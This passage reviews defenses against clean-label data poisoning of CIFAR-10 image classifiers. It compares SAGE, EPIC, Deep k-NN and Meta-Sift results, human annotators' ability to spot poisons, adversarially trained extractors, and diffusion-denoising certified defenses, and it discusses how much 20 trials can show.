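Han and colleagues ran several defenses on the same CIFAR-10 attacks that gave their undefended success rates, with 20 trials at each perturbation bound.

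*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) introduced another of the defenses, Meta-Sift, to pick out a small set of clean images, which many defenses need as a starting point. Meta-Sift looks for a split of the data such that a model trained on one part performs badly on the other, and keeps the images most likely to belong to the clean part. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test with *Poison Frogs!* images, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected contained no poisons. Han and colleagues instead discarded the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest.

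| Defense | Success at ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 22 | Poisons found, of 500 | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 25% | 35% | | |
| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 490–497 | 769–995 |
| EPIC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 374–454 | 9,190–9,196 |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 10% | 10% | 34–115 | 221–303 |
| Meta-Sift, reversed | 15% | 25% | 35% | 30–42 | 1,000 |

The last two columns give the range of averages across the three bounds. Meta-Sift found three to four times as many poisons as random removal would have, but the success rates did not change. This is weak evidence about how well it works for its intended use, since a method can reliably select 1,000 clean images without ranking the other 49,000 well.

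SAGE removed far fewer clean images than EPIC. Poisons made up 49% to 65% of the images SAGE removed. EPIC discarded about 18% of the training set, and only 4% to 5% of those images were poisons.

Even so, accuracy after EPIC's removals stayed at about 94.65%, marginally above the undefended level. Accuracy after SAGE was 92.6%, 93.9% and 94.3% at the three bounds. A linear head on a good frozen extractor needs relatively few images, so the victim can lose 8,800 clean ones without much harm. But when Han and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch against a gradient-matching attack, EPIC removed around 20,000 images and accuracy fell from about 95% to 88%.

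The two-point loss under SAGE at ε = 8 is harder to explain, because SAGE removed only about 505 clean images. These may have come mostly from the base class, but the paper does not report their classes.

It is also unclear why SAGE works so well. A collision in the victim's extractor often disappears in a different one, and SAGE uses an extractor that the attacker never targeted. Yet from two examples it found nearly all of the poisons while keeping most of the clean images in their class. It did almost as well against gradient matching, whose poisons need not collide with the target. SAGE may therefore detect something common to the attacker's pixel changes rather than the collision. Han and colleagues show that poisons and clean images separate in their tests but do not identify the cause.

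### Why removing a few poisons can be enough

Deep k-NN missed between 77% and 93% of the poisons on average, but the attack rarely succeeded afterward, probably because most poisons never got close to the target in feature space. A hard pixel bound restricts the search for poisons. A poison that still has the features of a frog has frogs as neighbors, so the filter keeps it, but it does little harm because the clean head makes almost no error on it. The poisons whose features ended up among those of airplanes are the most useful to the attacker and the easiest for Deep k-NN to find.

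The counts fit this account. As the bound increased, the average number of poisons that Deep k-NN found rose from 34 to 85 and then to 115, while the undefended attack also became more successful. The counts varied greatly between trials, with a standard deviation of 33 around the average of 34 at ε = 8. Perhaps the filter found many poisons in the few trials where the attack would have worked and almost none in the others. Results for individual trials could settle this, but Han and colleagues don't report them.

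Deep k-NN may also have used a different feature extractor from the one the attacker targeted, in which case it would have missed some real collisions. Han and colleagues do not state which extractor it used.

The results for Bullseye Polytope are stronger evidence, because that attack succeeded in every undefended trial at ε = 8 and ε = 16. Deep k-NN found an average of 65 of its 500 poisons at ε = 8, and success fell to 20%. At ε = 16 it found 176, and success fell to 0%. The hundreds of poisons that remained were usually not enough. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who searched for the smallest set of Bullseye Polytope poisons that could make an attack succeed and found that it contained about 90% of them. If an attack needs that many of its poisons, a filter can stop it by removing a small share, such as the 13% found at ε = 8.

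### What 20 trials can settle

At ε = 8, the undefended attack succeeded only three times, so the 0% scores at this bound are weak evidence for any of the defenses. If a defense did nothing and the three successes fell at random among 40 runs, half of them defended, all three would be in the undefended half about 12% of the time. The same calculation gives about 2% for the five successes at ε = 16 and 0.4% for the seven at ε = 22, which makes chance a much less likely explanation for the results of SAGE and EPIC.

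A defense that scores 0% may still let some attacks through. If the true success rate after a defense were 14%, 20 trials would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. The results also do not establish that SAGE stops more attacks than Deep k-NN, since each 10% score represents two successes.

Across the three bounds, the attack succeeded in 15 of 60 trials without a defense, in four with Deep k-NN and in none with SAGE or EPIC. This is fairly good evidence that all three defenses help. But the trials at different bounds may have used the same targets, in which case they are not 60 independent tests.

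### Human inspection and the cost of verified poisons

SAGE depends on someone recognizing at least a couple of poisons. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from Zeng and colleagues, who recruited 48 annotators from three data-labeling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each set including 100 poisons from a different attack, and gave each set to three annotators. The annotators judged whether each image was clean and matched the label shown with it.

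They caught about 92% of the images where only the label had been changed. When an attack changed the image but kept the correct label, they missed over 86% of the poisons. They also wrongly flagged about 9% of clean images, so an altered image was only slightly more likely to be flagged than a clean one.

The 86% is an average over five attacks, some of them backdoors, so it does not measure feature collision alone. Zeng and colleagues also note that they used only one dataset, and its images are tiny. A collision poison with a visible fish tail, like the example in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, should be easier to spot in a large photograph.

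These error rates would make it hard for ordinary annotators to supply SAGE's verified set. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a perfect inspector working in random order would need to look at about 200 images to find two. The annotators would need to look at more than 1,400, and would wrongly flag around 130 clean images along the way. Han and colleagues therefore assume careful forensic checking instead of quick visual screening, and suggest that investigations of past incidents could provide confirmed examples.

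Han and colleagues did not test what happens to SAGE if the verified set contains mistakes. Other defenses can be very sensitive to such mistakes. Zeng and colleagues found that a single poison among 100 supposedly clean images ruined one poison detector. SAGE also did worse when Han and colleagues drew the clean images at random instead of evenly from every class. It then needed about five verified poisons to find most of the others, and it removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

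The known poisons must also resemble the unknown ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would make them less effective, and Han and colleagues leave this possibility for future work. If two attackers with different targets poisoned the same dataset, two known poisons from the first attack might not help much in detecting the second.

### Extractors that resist small changes

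A victim can try to make collisions harder to create, instead of removing poisons. Adversarial training may do this by making the extractor's features less sensitive to small pixel changes. An attacker would then have to alter the frog more visibly to give it the features of an airplane.

Peri and colleagues tested extractors trained this way, with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value, against the polytope attack. The extractors stopped 98.6% of attacks that had succeeded against ordinary networks, but average accuracy fell from about 94% to 85%. They reported no such test for feature collision. The attacker had also computed the poisons on other networks, so the result does not show how well the extractors would resist an attacker who knew their exact weights, as is normally assumed for feature collision.

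### Denoising and certified defenses

Another approach is to clean every training image, whether or not it looks suspicious. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add random noise to the training images and remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct natural images from noisy ones. The noise disrupts the attacker's precise pixel changes, which the diffusion model is not trained to restore.

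A test of denoising as a defense on CIFAR-10 used a modified version of Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark. Against a known, frozen extractor, feature collision succeeded 68.8% of the time when the attack limited the change to each pixel value, and 99.0% when it limited the total distance from the base image. After denoising with a noise level of σ = 0.1, both rates fell to 0%, and accuracy dropped only from 93.6% to 93.3%. Because the undefended attack was much stronger than in the 2026 comparison, these results are more convincing evidence that a defense can stop it. Heavier noise brought no further benefit and reduced accuracy, which was 79.9% at σ = 1 in the test with the distance limit.

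A certified defense goes further and provides a mathematical guarantee that a limited amount of poisoning cannot change a prediction. To obtain one, Hong and colleagues repeat the process with fresh noise, train a new classifier each time and take a majority vote on the test image. If the winning class receives at least a share *p* of the votes, the prediction is safe, with high probability, against any change to the training data smaller than

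*R* = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.32. The certificate is expensive, since Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models for theirs, which took 1.7 days of computing on one graphics processor. They found that a single model trained on denoised data often resists the attacks in practice, but one model gives no certificate.

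The guarantee is also much too small to cover these attacks. The limit *R* applies to the combined changes in all the training images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a single CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 puts the poison a distance of about 1.7 from the original. At σ = 0.1, even 10,000 unanimous models would certify a distance of only about 0.3. The drop to 0% is therefore an experimental result, and a stronger attack might still get through.

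Other certified defenses assume a limit on the number of poisons instead of the size of their changes. They divide the training set into separate subsets, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each poison affects one subset, so it can change only one vote. To withstand 500 poisons, however, the winning class must lead by more than 1,000 votes. That requires more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
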